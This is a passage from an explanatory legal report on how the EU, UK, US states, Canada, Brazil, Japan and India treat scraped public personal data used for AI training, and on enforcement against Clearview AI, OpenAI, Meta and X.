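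Noyb's argument about the safeguards is stronger. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to a company's general duty to comply with the GDPR, both of which already apply when a developer relies on legitimate interest. People would gain a wider right to object only where the developer uses another legal basis.

The rule on sensitive data would probably matter more in practice. It would give developers a clear exception in place of a doubtful comparison to search engines, removing the strongest legal argument against large scrapes. It would do little to protect people whose health or religion appears in the data unless the developer happens to find that information.

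Supporters of looser rules have other objections. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that an earlier draft had moved much of the reform into non-binding explanations and guidance from the EDPB, which would give the board more power. The October text restores some of what that draft had weakened, but still has the board explain how companies should pseudonymise data.

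Noyb and Zyte both claim that the rules they oppose would favour the largest companies. Noyb expects big platforms to gain most from permission to use the data they already hold, while Zyte expects them to gain from rules that keep competitors out. The claims are compatible, since a platform with billions of posts benefits when the law treats its data collection more generously than that of others.

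Noyb also writes that Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is poor evidence that it opposed the AI article.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same three-part test. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). After consulting on generative AI in 2024, the ICO concluded that legitimate interest was the only basis realistically available for training on scraped personal data. It put more weight on licensing as an alternative than the EDPB's draft does, and said developers must show why they cannot get data that way.

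The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which an organisation can skip the balancing test. AI training is not on the list. The Act also confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research, which benefits from looser rules, but a developer would still have to show that building its product is scientific. *GC and Others* was decided before the UK left the EU, so it remains part of UK case law, although senior courts can depart from it. Any change that the Digital Omnibus makes to the GDPR would not apply in the UK unless the UK Parliament adopted it.

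## How do the United States and other countries treat publicly available data?

The United States has no general federal privacy law. More than twenty states have passed their own, and many of them exempt publicly available information, so a company that scrapes an open web page may have no legal duties to the people described on it. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to scrape the same page. Canada, Brazil, Japan and India each have different rules for publicly available data.

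### The exemption in California and Oregon

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gives the state's residents rights over "personal information", such as the right to see what a business holds about them and to stop the business selling it. Publicly available information does not count as personal information. The current definition, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) proposed to narrow, covers:

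1. information lawfully made available from government records;
2. information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully available to the general public, either from the consumer or from widely distributed media;
3. information made available by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience.

The exemption used to be much narrower. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), an analysis of the same bill, the original Act exempted only government records, and only if a business used them for a purpose compatible with the government's own. Legislators dropped the purpose condition in 2019. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that added the second and third items to the exemption, though it strengthened the Act in other ways. Hong and colleagues suggest that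 public data may lose the exemption when a company uses it for a new purpose, but that describes the 2018 text better than the current one.

Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge is never "publicly available", and the third item does not cover what someone shared with a restricted audience. If Ruth Hallam tells a closed group about her illness and a member reposts it, the repost should not count as publicly available.

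The Oregon Legislature's *SB 619* (2023) exempts data available through government records or widely distributed media, and data that a company "reasonably has understood" a consumer to have lawfully made public. The exemption has no clause on biometrics or audiences. The lack of an audience clause probably matters little, because a post to a closed group isn't public anyway. Oregon does not treat a photograph as biometric data, but a company that computes a faceprint from one to identify somebody has created new data that nobody published.

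Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool cannot qualify for either exemption, because a crawler does not check whether people meant to publish what it copies, so its operator has no reasonable basis for believing that they did. This argument is strong for leaked documents, such as the medical photographs someone found in LAION-5B, but much weaker for news articles, since both laws exempt "widely distributed media" whether or not the person wanted the coverage. Neither law defines that term. Hong and colleagues would limit it to journalism and deliberately public communications, while a developer would want it to include any popular website.

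### A student in the news

Suppose a large commercial developer trains an image generator on the news photograph from the CommonPool audit that shows a couple. A secondary-school student supplied the photograph along with an interview about attending a queer event, and the caption names the student.

California normally treats information about sexual orientation as "sensitive" and lets people limit how businesses use it. But the exemption covers sensitive information too, and this item came from a news site, so the student cannot limit its use. The limit on biometrics would help only if the developer used the face to identify someone, which face recognition companies do but developers of image generators normally do not.

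The result in Oregon is the same. Hong and colleagues write that Oregon requires consent before anyone processes a child's data, whatever its source. However, the statute defines sensitive data as a type of personal data, so data outside the definition of personal data cannot be sensitive. The statute also defines a child as someone under 13, which would exclude nearly all secondary-school students. Even without the exemption, the developer could cite a provision that allows internal research to develop products or technology, although it would have to prove that its use of the data was necessary and proportionate.

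Under the GDPR, the photograph and caption are personal data. Attending the event doesn't establish the student's orientation, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that data from which someone could infer it also gets special protection. The developer could reply that the student manifestly made the information public. The developer would still have to pass the balancing test, in which the student's age counts against it, and respond to any objection from the student. It might win, but it has to justify using the data, which neither American law requires.

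The difference is greater for the student's partner, who is also in the photograph but may never have spoken to the newspaper. In Europe, the student's interview doesn't count as the partner making their own sexual orientation public. In California and Oregon, publication in the news is enough to exempt the picture of both people, regardless of who spoke to the reporter.

### Free speech and the attempt to narrow the exemption

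Senate Bill 435 would have deleted the third item in California's definition and removed the words "a business has a reasonable basis to believe" from the second. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that supported the bill, argued that under the third item anything people tell one company is arguably public unless they tell it not to share the information. Businesses replied that they often cannot know how a fact became public. They gave the example of a conference's published list of speakers, whose names might no longer be exempt if the bill passed.

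Their constitutional argument rests on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that creating and sharing information is speech. The Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that Vermont had singled out certain speakers and messages, whereas SB 435 would apply to all businesses.

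That answer deals with *Sorrell* better than with the constitutional protection for publishing true facts. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Court ruled that a newspaper could not be liable for printing a rape victim's name it had lawfully obtained from a police report. A law that stopped a company from repeating the student's name after a newspaper printed it might fail for similar reasons. Copying the name into a training set is less like publishing, because the developer is not trying to tell anyone about the student. Legislators therefore probably have more room to regulate collection than what people may repeat.

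In August 2026, a committee held back the bill. The bill would not have helped the student anyway, because it kept the exemption for widely distributed media.

Hong and colleagues have drafted a stricter rule. Indiscriminately scraped data would lose the exemption unless the developer showed that the person had made it public without restriction and knowingly intended unlimited reuse, and that the website's terms clearly allowed scraping. The rule would cover the student's photograph and most of what a search engine collects. Because hardly anybody who posts online intends unlimited reuse, it would in practice nearly end the exemption for large scrapes. Zyte's objection to robots.txt, that a platform may refuse scraping against its users' wishes, also applies to requiring the website's permission.

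### Why platforms do most of the suing

Disputes between companies have produced most of the leading American rulings on scraping. A platform can detect scraping in its server logs and enforce its terms of service, while the people described on its pages usually have no contract with the scraper and no property right in facts about themselves. State privacy laws give them little help in court, since individuals can sue under the CCPA mainly over data breaches, and only the attorney general can enforce Oregon's law. Some people have sued scrapers and AI developers on other grounds.

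The best-known case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. In 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ, an analytics company, to stop copying its members' public profiles. LinkedIn cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2019, and again in 2022, that the law probably does not apply to pages open to everyone. The court compared authorisation to a gate, such as a password requirement, which a public page does not have.

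LinkedIn had argued partly that scraping threatened its members' privacy. One of hiQ's products flagged employees who might be about to leave their jobs, and more than 50 million members had at some time used a setting that stops LinkedIn from announcing changes to their profiles. The judges thought that people might choose the setting just to avoid bothering their contacts, and found little evidence that members expected privacy in a public profile. No member was a party to the case. The ruling was preliminary, and LinkedIn later won on its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. In December 2022, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop scraping and delete the data.

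Contract claims are less reliable against a scraper that never logs in. In January 2024, a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. In May, another judge dismissed X's case against the same company. X does not own its users' posts and has only a non-exclusive licence to them. The judge reasoned that if X could use its terms to forbid copying, it would create a private copyright system that overrode choices Congress made in the Copyright Act, such as leaving facts free to copy and permitting fair use. He also observed that X was willing to let others copy its users' posts if they paid. The court later allowed X to proceed with claims about the burden on its servers.

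The ruling leaves copyright with the users, but copyright covers only what they write, not what others write about them. If a neighbour writes about Ruth's illness, the neighbour owns the copyright and Ruth has no claim to it.

More recent suits target AI companies directly. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping its forums in breach of its terms. In its complaint, Reddit says that its licences with Google and OpenAI include protections for users' deleted posts, and that Anthropic had no licence. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, and three scraping companies, alleging that they got around technical barriers to take its content from Google's results. As evidence, Reddit described a test post that only Google's crawler could reach but that appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Even if Reddit wins both cases, it can still sell licences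 to the same posts, and people described in someone else's posts would have no say.

An early ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about a shopping agent rather than training data, shows the platform's control even more clearly. In March 2026, a federal judge found that Perplexity had probably broken the anti-hacking law by entering password-protected Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the resulting order on hold.

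### Disclosure and deletion

California requires developers to disclose more about their data than most states do. Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it contains personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to suspend the law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets, but the judge declined in March 2026.

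The law borrows the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes publicly available information, so a developer could argue that a dataset full of names from news sites contains no personal information. A summary also doesn't list individual pages, unlike the searchable list that the EDPB recommends.

The CCPA's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it does not cover data scraped from elsewhere. Oregon's right is wider and expressly includes data from other sources and data derived from them, but it still does not apply to public information, which is exempt.

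California partly fills this gap with a platform where residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request. It opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests in August. This is easier than writing to hundreds of companies, but it does little about AI training. Data brokers are businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, and a developer that scrapes pages to train its own model does not sell that information. Brokers may also keep publicly available information, though they must now disclose whether they sold data to, or shared it with, a generative AI developer in the past year.

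Two other parts of California's law may be more useful. Since 2025, the CCPA has stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The Hamburg regulator takes nearly the opposite view, that a language model contains none. The CCPA also counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this holds even if the business drew them from public sources. A company that combined Ruth's four pages and recorded her diagnosis would have to show it to her on request, even if it had no obligations to her regarding the pages themselves. She might not be able to make the company delete the diagnosis, because the company did not collect it from her.

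### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, the bill would exempt publicly available information in terms very similar to California's, including information shared by someone the consumer had disclosed it to. Individuals could not sue under the bill. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, expect it to override state privacy laws and probably state data broker registries too. California's privacy agency opposes the bill partly because it would undermine the deletion platform, as Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026) reports.

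A national law would help people in states without a privacy law, but it would also stop other states from experimenting. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists Connecticut, Maryland and Virginia among the states that have recently amended their laws, with new restrictions on matters such as face recognition and inferences about sensitive traits. Those restrictions come closer to addressing the collective harms of scraping than anything in the federal bill's exemption. Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan in September that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

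In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would do more to protect people, by letting them sue companies that train AI on their personal data without express consent. Like the SECURE Data Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Federal Data Stewardship Act, announced on 3 December in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), concerns the government's own handling of personal data.

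### Canada, Brazil, Japan and India

| Country | Does privacy law cover public data? | Does it have a special rule for AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, but companies need no consent for a short list of public sources | No |
| Brazil | Yes, and companies must consider why the data was made public | No |
| Japan | Yes, but collecting ordinary personal data needs no consent | The regulator has proposed one for sensitive data |
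| India | Not if the person published it, or a law required its publication | No, though an exemption for research and statistics might apply |

Canada's federal law normally requires consent, but regulations list exceptions, including public directories, court records, and newspapers or similar publications if the person provided the information. The student's interview would fit this last exception, but using information about a partner who had not spoken to the paper would still require consent. The exceptions remove only the need for consent, so a company must still have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The American exemptions, by contrast, exclude public data from the law altogether.

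Canadian courts have also had to consider free expression. In May 2025, in a case about Clearview AI, an Alberta court held that the exception in the province's similar rule was unconstitutionally narrow because it would require even an ordinary search engine to obtain consent. The court widened the exception to cover material that people had intentionally made public on the internet. Clearview still lost because the court accepted the regulator's finding that the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the faces. The ruling suggests that a country can protect search engines without exempting every scraper, although someone then has to judge each company's purpose.

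Brazil's data protection law comes closest to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. Anyone who uses publicly accessible personal data must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available. Companies do not need consent to use facts that people have manifestly made public about themselves, but people keep their other rights over those facts. The law has separate, stricter grounds for using sensitive data, including data on a person's sex life, and the person having made the data public is not one of them. As written, Brazilian law may therefore protect the student better than European law does.

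Japan's privacy law covers public data but demands less of the companies that collect it. They must specify a purpose and either tell people or announce it publicly. They need consent for sensitive categories of data, unless the person or the press, among others, has already published the information. Sexual orientation is not among these categories, so the student's photograph would be ordinary data. In 2025, Japan's regulator proposed dropping the consent requirement for any sensitive data that is already public, if a company uses it only to produce statistics or similar general results. Developing AI would count as such a use. The proposal resembles Bun and colleagues' distinction between learning about a population and learning about a person. It would work only if the model did not also retain facts about individuals. Japan's well-known copyright exception for data analysis does not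 remove any duty under privacy law.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 comes closest to the American position, but its exemption depends on who published the data. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, such as views blogged on social media, the Act's own example. Rules issued in November 2025 delay its main duties for 18 months. Once these apply, a developer could freely use a jobseeker's own contact details from an online résumé, but would generally need a referee's consent to use the referee's phone number from the same page. The Act has no general equivalent of Europe's legitimate interest basis, so a developer that cannot separate the two kinds of data may find such a page harder to use lawfully in India than in Europe, unless the research exemption applies.

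## What have regulators, courts and collective lawsuits achieved?

A ruling that a company scraped people's data unlawfully does little for them unless the company then pays, deletes the data or changes its practices. The face recognition company Clearview AI is the best test case, because regulators and courts in Europe and North America have spent more than six years trying to make it do all three. They have limited whom it can sell to, but most of the fines remain unpaid and its database has kept growing. Action against generative AI developers has mostly produced notices, objection forms and delays.

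### From a scraped photograph to a police search

Judge Hamilton's opinion in *In re: Clearview AI* (2026), from the US appeals court in Chicago, describes how the company's "search engine for faces" works:

1. A crawler copies photographs from social media and other public web pages, and records where it found each one.
2. Software converts each face into a "facial vector", a string of numbers that describes its geometry. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar strings.
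3. A customer uploads a picture of someone unknown, such as a still from a security camera, and the software computes a vector for that face too.
4. The system returns the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from.

A search could therefore find the wedding guest in the photographer's advertisement even if she had never posted a picture of herself. The linked pages may reveal her name, friends, religion or politics. The match may also be wrong. In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Louisiana relied on a Clearview result to seek the arrest of a man in Georgia, who spent six days in jail for thefts he did not commit.

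The American lawsuits against Clearview began after the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Its early customers included private businesses, and the department store Macy's is a defendant in the litigation. Clearview now sells only to US government agencies and their contractors. Its database holds more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review.

### European fines that nobody has collected

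| Country | What the regulator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Fined Clearview €20 million and ordered deletion, 2022 | Unpaid and data not deleted in April 2025 |
| Greece | Fined it €20 million, July 2022 | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| France | Fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop, October 2022, then added €5.2 million in May 2023 | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| Netherlands | Fined it €30.5 million, 2024, and threatened up to €5.1 million more | Unpaid, according to noyb |
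| Austria | Ordered it to delete one complainant's data | No fine and no general ban |
| United Kingdom | Fined it £7.5 million and ordered deletion, May 2022 | Still in the courts |

The four EU countries that fined Clearview imposed a total of €95.7 million. That roughly matches noyb's claim, reported in Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*, that Clearview owes more than $100 million. The second French sum is a penalty for not showing that it had obeyed the order to stop, according to Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon Clearview AI* (2023). Fortune (2024) instead calls it a fine for failing to pay the first one.

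Clearview has no offices in the EU, so regulators there have nothing to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Three years after Italy fined the company, a member of the Italian authority was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to officially notify Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Pinsent Masons explains that Clearview never objected to its Dutch fine and so lost the right to appeal, which makes the fine legally final but no easier to collect.

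A Greek digital-rights lawyer quoted in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) called his country's ruling "historic", and as a statement of law it was. The Austrian decision was much narrower. According to Biometric Update, the regulator told Clearview to delete the complainant's data, although everyone else in the database had the same grievance.

Noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping to hold executives personally responsible. Regulators have had more success with customers in their jurisdiction. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully, and the Dutch authority has warned organisations there not to use it. These measures can keep the service from being used in Europe, but they do not remove Europeans' data from its database.

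### Does British and Canadian law reach the company?

The UK has not yet tried to collect its fine from Clearview. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, but the Upper Tribunal reversed most of that decision in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring UK residents' behaviour and that serving foreign governments does not put it outside UK data protection law.

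Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour;
- if not, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers;
- if it does, whether the processing is exempt because those customers are foreign states.

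Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on the regulator's side, argued that state immunity protects only governments, not their private suppliers. Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This claim may be exaggerated, but it suggests the company fears a deletion order more than a fine it might never pay.

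By early December, the press had reported no judgment. Even if the regulator wins, the case will go back to the first tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. Reports that Clearview has "lost its appeal" against the fine are therefore premature.

Canadian regulators have won more consistently. In February 2021, the federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec jointly found that Clearview had broken Canadian law. They recommended that it leave the Canadian market, stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it already had. The three provincial commissioners later turned these recommendations into orders. BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) reports that British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld that province's order on 18 February 2026. A Quebec court also ruled for that province's commissioner this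 year.

Alberta's Court of Appeal then ruled against Clearview AI on 4 December. According to *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026), Clearview argued that Alberta had no authority over an American company that had sold nothing in Canada since July 2020. The judges replied that Clearview had previously sold its service in the province and had built a business that could not avoid collecting Albertans' faces. By this reasoning, a scraper cannot escape a place's privacy law by collecting so indiscriminately that it doesn't know which people live there.

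The practical effects are less clear. Clearview, which had supplied the national police force, left Canada while the commissioners were still investigating. Its departure stopped only the sales, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it deleted Canadians' pictures. The litigation may also continue. In April, the company asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal in the British Columbia case, and the parties finished their written arguments about that request in June, according to the court's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

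### Paying victims in company shares

The clearest change in Clearview's conduct came from a lawsuit in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to obtain consent before collecting face geometry and lets people sue over violations. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the law and won a settlement in 2022 that permanently bars Clearview from giving private businesses access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. The company also had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches, though they must send Clearview a photograph to do so.

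A separate class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, sought money from Clearview. The retired judge who mediated the talks said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. Under the settlement, the class would instead receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company floated on the stock market or was sold. A court-appointed official could also choose to sell the stake, or to demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion.

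Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If all 340 million or so people in the United States were in the database and claimed, then before legal fees an Illinois resident would get about 71 cents, a Californian 36 cents and a Texan 7 cents. Far fewer people would claim in practice, so each would get more, but the fund was small for the number of faces involved.

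Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the Clearview AI deal effectively made class members endorse the scraping they were suing over, since they would gain if the company prospered. A coalition of states wanted an order to stop Clearview from using class members' faces or, failing that, a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

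On 13 July 2026, the appeals court cancelled the settlement for a different reason. Every class representative who had approved it came from a favoured state, so nobody had represented the people who were to get a single share. None of the eight original representatives had agreed to the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them with four others. The judges accepted that stronger state laws might justify larger payments, but held that someone with the weaker claim had to take part in deciding how much larger.

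The court saw no inherent problem with paying class members in equity or omitting an order to stop scraping, so a new settlement could do both. Hamilton reasoned that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model without a trial, and that a trial might have left it unable to pay. Class members have so far received no money.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data for training, had identified no legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

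ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, added an age check, and created a form for people in Europe to object to the use of their data, whether or not they had an account. These were gains, especially for people who appear in scraped pages but had never used ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not have to delete its training data or retrain its models.

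In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy over the period concerned. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The lasting results of the Italian case therefore come from the month-long ban, which stopped OpenAI from serving Italian customers until it made changes.

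### Meta's public posts

Meta planned to start training its AI models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. Noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for most large American technology companies, asked Meta to wait. Meta delayed the training for almost a year, and in that time it made its notices clearer, simplified the objection form and gave people longer to object.

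The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's AI training before it began on 27 May 2025. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an urgent injunction on 23 May, holding after a brief review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Hamburg's data protection authority had considered its own emergency order but dropped the idea soon after the ruling. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then brought a similar application in Schleswig, which the court rejected in August because SOMI had waited too long to claim urgency.

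The Cologne ruling came from urgent proceedings, so it does not settle the law for the rest of Europe, or even for a full trial in Germany. Its practical effect was still considerable, because once training has begun, a model may absorb the data before a later judgment arrives. A user's objection covers only their own posts, so what friends have written about them may stay in the training data.

Brazil's data protection authority at first went further, suspending Meta's AI training in July 2024 and threatening daily fines. It let the training resume at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform people properly and make it easier to object.

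### The Irish regulator, X and private messages

The Data Protection Commission used a stronger power against X in August 2024, when it asked Ireland's High Court to restrict the company's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and it made the commitment permanent in September. The agreement did not cover posts from later months, and neither side explained what would happen to versions of Grok already trained on the earlier posts. In April 2025, the commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

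Much of the Data Protection Commission's work on AI is less public. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them. These discussions can prevent harms that a later order could not undo. Their success is hard to judge, because outsiders seldom know what a company would have done without them.

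After the Data Protection Commission intervened, several companies that had planned to train models on data from private messages committed not to, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). AI agents could read these messages once users connected the agents to their email or chat accounts. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because people who write to an agent's user may not know that the agent is reading their messages. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data.

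If the companies keep their commitments, these will have done more to protect people than most of the fines against Clearview, because nobody's messages will need to be removed. They also protect everyone in a conversation without requiring each person to opt out. However, the commission has not named the companies or published the commitments, so only the regulator and the companies can check whether they are kept. The commitments also cover only private correspondence, not the scraping of public pages. For public data, the statement is mostly a reminder that users can opt out.

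### Joint statements on scraping

In August 2023, twelve data protection authorities from around the world issued a joint statement that privacy law still protects public data. They addressed it to social media companies rather than scrapers, and urged the companies to limit how many pages an account can visit, detect bots, block suspicious addresses and send legal warnings. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, attributes the focus on platforms partly to exemptions for public data, which make it difficult to pursue whoever uses the data later.

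In a follow-up statement in October 2024, sixteen authorities added that platforms must obey the law when they use their own users' posts to develop AI, and warned that a contract allowing someone to scrape doesn't make the scraping lawful. Neither the first statement nor the follow-up is binding, and many large platforms already used most of the recommended defences. The statements are mainly useful as a shared position that regulators can cite when a company says it didn't know public data was protected.

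### Why American class actions struggle

Class actions seem well suited to harms that are small for each person but large in total. In June 2023, the plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI* accused the company of taking the personal information of hundreds of millions of internet users without their consent. They withdrew the case that September. The same law firm tried again, but in May 2024 a federal judge dismissed its complaint of about 200 pages because it was so full of rhetoric and policy grievances that he could hardly identify the legal claims. A similar suit against Google continued as a copyright case after the plaintiffs dropped their privacy claims.

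No court in these cases ruled that training on scraped personal data is harmless. But even a better-drafted complaint would face a serious obstacle, because federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a page about Ruth Hallam that sits unseen in a training set may not count as such an injury, and she would have trouble showing that the page was there at all.

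In two decisions, courts required plaintiffs to show a specific privacy injury. In 2023, a judge rejected privacy claims over GitHub's coding assistant because the programmers who sued had not identified any particular private information of theirs at stake. In August 2025, in *Popa v. Microsoft*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that a woman could not sue over Microsoft software that had recorded her movements on a pet-supplies website, because she had not shown that it captured anything embarrassing or private. Plaintiffs in an AI training case could meet this requirement by proving that a chatbot revealed one person's telephone number. But relying on such individual proof makes it harder to argue that one trial can decide the matter for millions of people.

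BIPA avoids much of the problem by setting damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, which people can claim without proving further harm. Other companies have paid to settle claims under it, including Facebook ($650 million), Google ($100 million) and TikTok ($92 million). Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers expect settlements to shrink because a federal appeals court has applied a 2024 amendment to older cases. The amendment limits each person to one recovery, however many times a company scanned them. BIPA covers face geometry and other biometrics, but not what people write.

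In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies it had downloaded. Copyright law set a minimum sum for each infringed work, and the parties could compile a list of the books. People described on scraped pages have no equivalent minimum sum, and no comparable list of them can be compiled.

Even a successful privacy case may pay class members nothing. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that a federal appeals court has approved a $62 million settlement over Google's collection of location data. The money goes to lawyers and outside organisations because paying every class member would be "infeasible". Such a deal can still deter companies and fund privacy work, but it is poorly suited to people who need compensation for a specific harm.

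Courts elsewhere have raised similar objections. A Canadian case over shopping-mall directories that allegedly recorded visitors' biometric data failed partly because there was no identifiable class, according to Bennett Jones' *Courts Continue Close Scrutiny of Privacy Class Actions* (2026). In 2021, the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim damages from Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users without evidence of what each had suffered. In October 2026, the same court took up a case on whether modest distress after a data breach is enough for compensation. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* think the case could revive mass claims.

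### European representative actions

Since June 2023, an EU directive has required member states to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups of people, including over breaches of the GDPR. An organisation that only wants a company to stop does not have to prove that any individual lost anything, a requirement that defeats many American plaintiffs. The consumer centre in Cologne lost because the judges thought Meta's training was probably lawful, not because the centre had failed to show that a user was harmed.

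People must still prove damage to get compensation, but a German ruling has made that easier. In 2018 and 2019, scrapers exploited Facebook's friend-finding feature to link telephone numbers to profiles, and in 2021 someone published the details of 533 million users. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million for failing to design the feature safely. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, even without misuse or particular distress, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. If each of the roughly six million Germans affected received that, the total would be about €600 million.

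Germany's national consumer federation brought a collective case the following month so that people would not each have to prove Meta's liability. The reasoning may not fully apply to AI training. Those users lost control of telephone numbers that many had kept off their public profiles, whereas a developer would argue that someone who posts on an open page has already given up control.

### Orders to delete a model

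Deleting a model addresses shared harm more directly than paying individuals, because it removes what the model learned from some people and could use to make guesses about others. Through settlements, the FTC has obtained several orders requiring companies to delete models. In 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete both the face recognition models it had built with customers' pictures and the pictures themselves. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

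Both companies dealt directly with the people whose data they used. The case against Everalbum rested on what it had told its customers, and the case against WW rested on a statute about children. A developer that scrapes strangers' pages has promised them nothing, and most of the people on those pages are adults, so the same remedy is harder to obtain from the FTC.

European regulators have a broader power and, according to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, may order a developer to erase an unlawfully built model if milder measures are not enough. No regulator appears to have done this to a large general-purpose model. Such an order would take a useful product away from everyone who relies on it, perhaps because of a small part of the training data. A court would therefore probably ask whether retraining or output filters could solve the problem. The order would also not reach copies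 people had already downloaded.

### A data cooperative in practice

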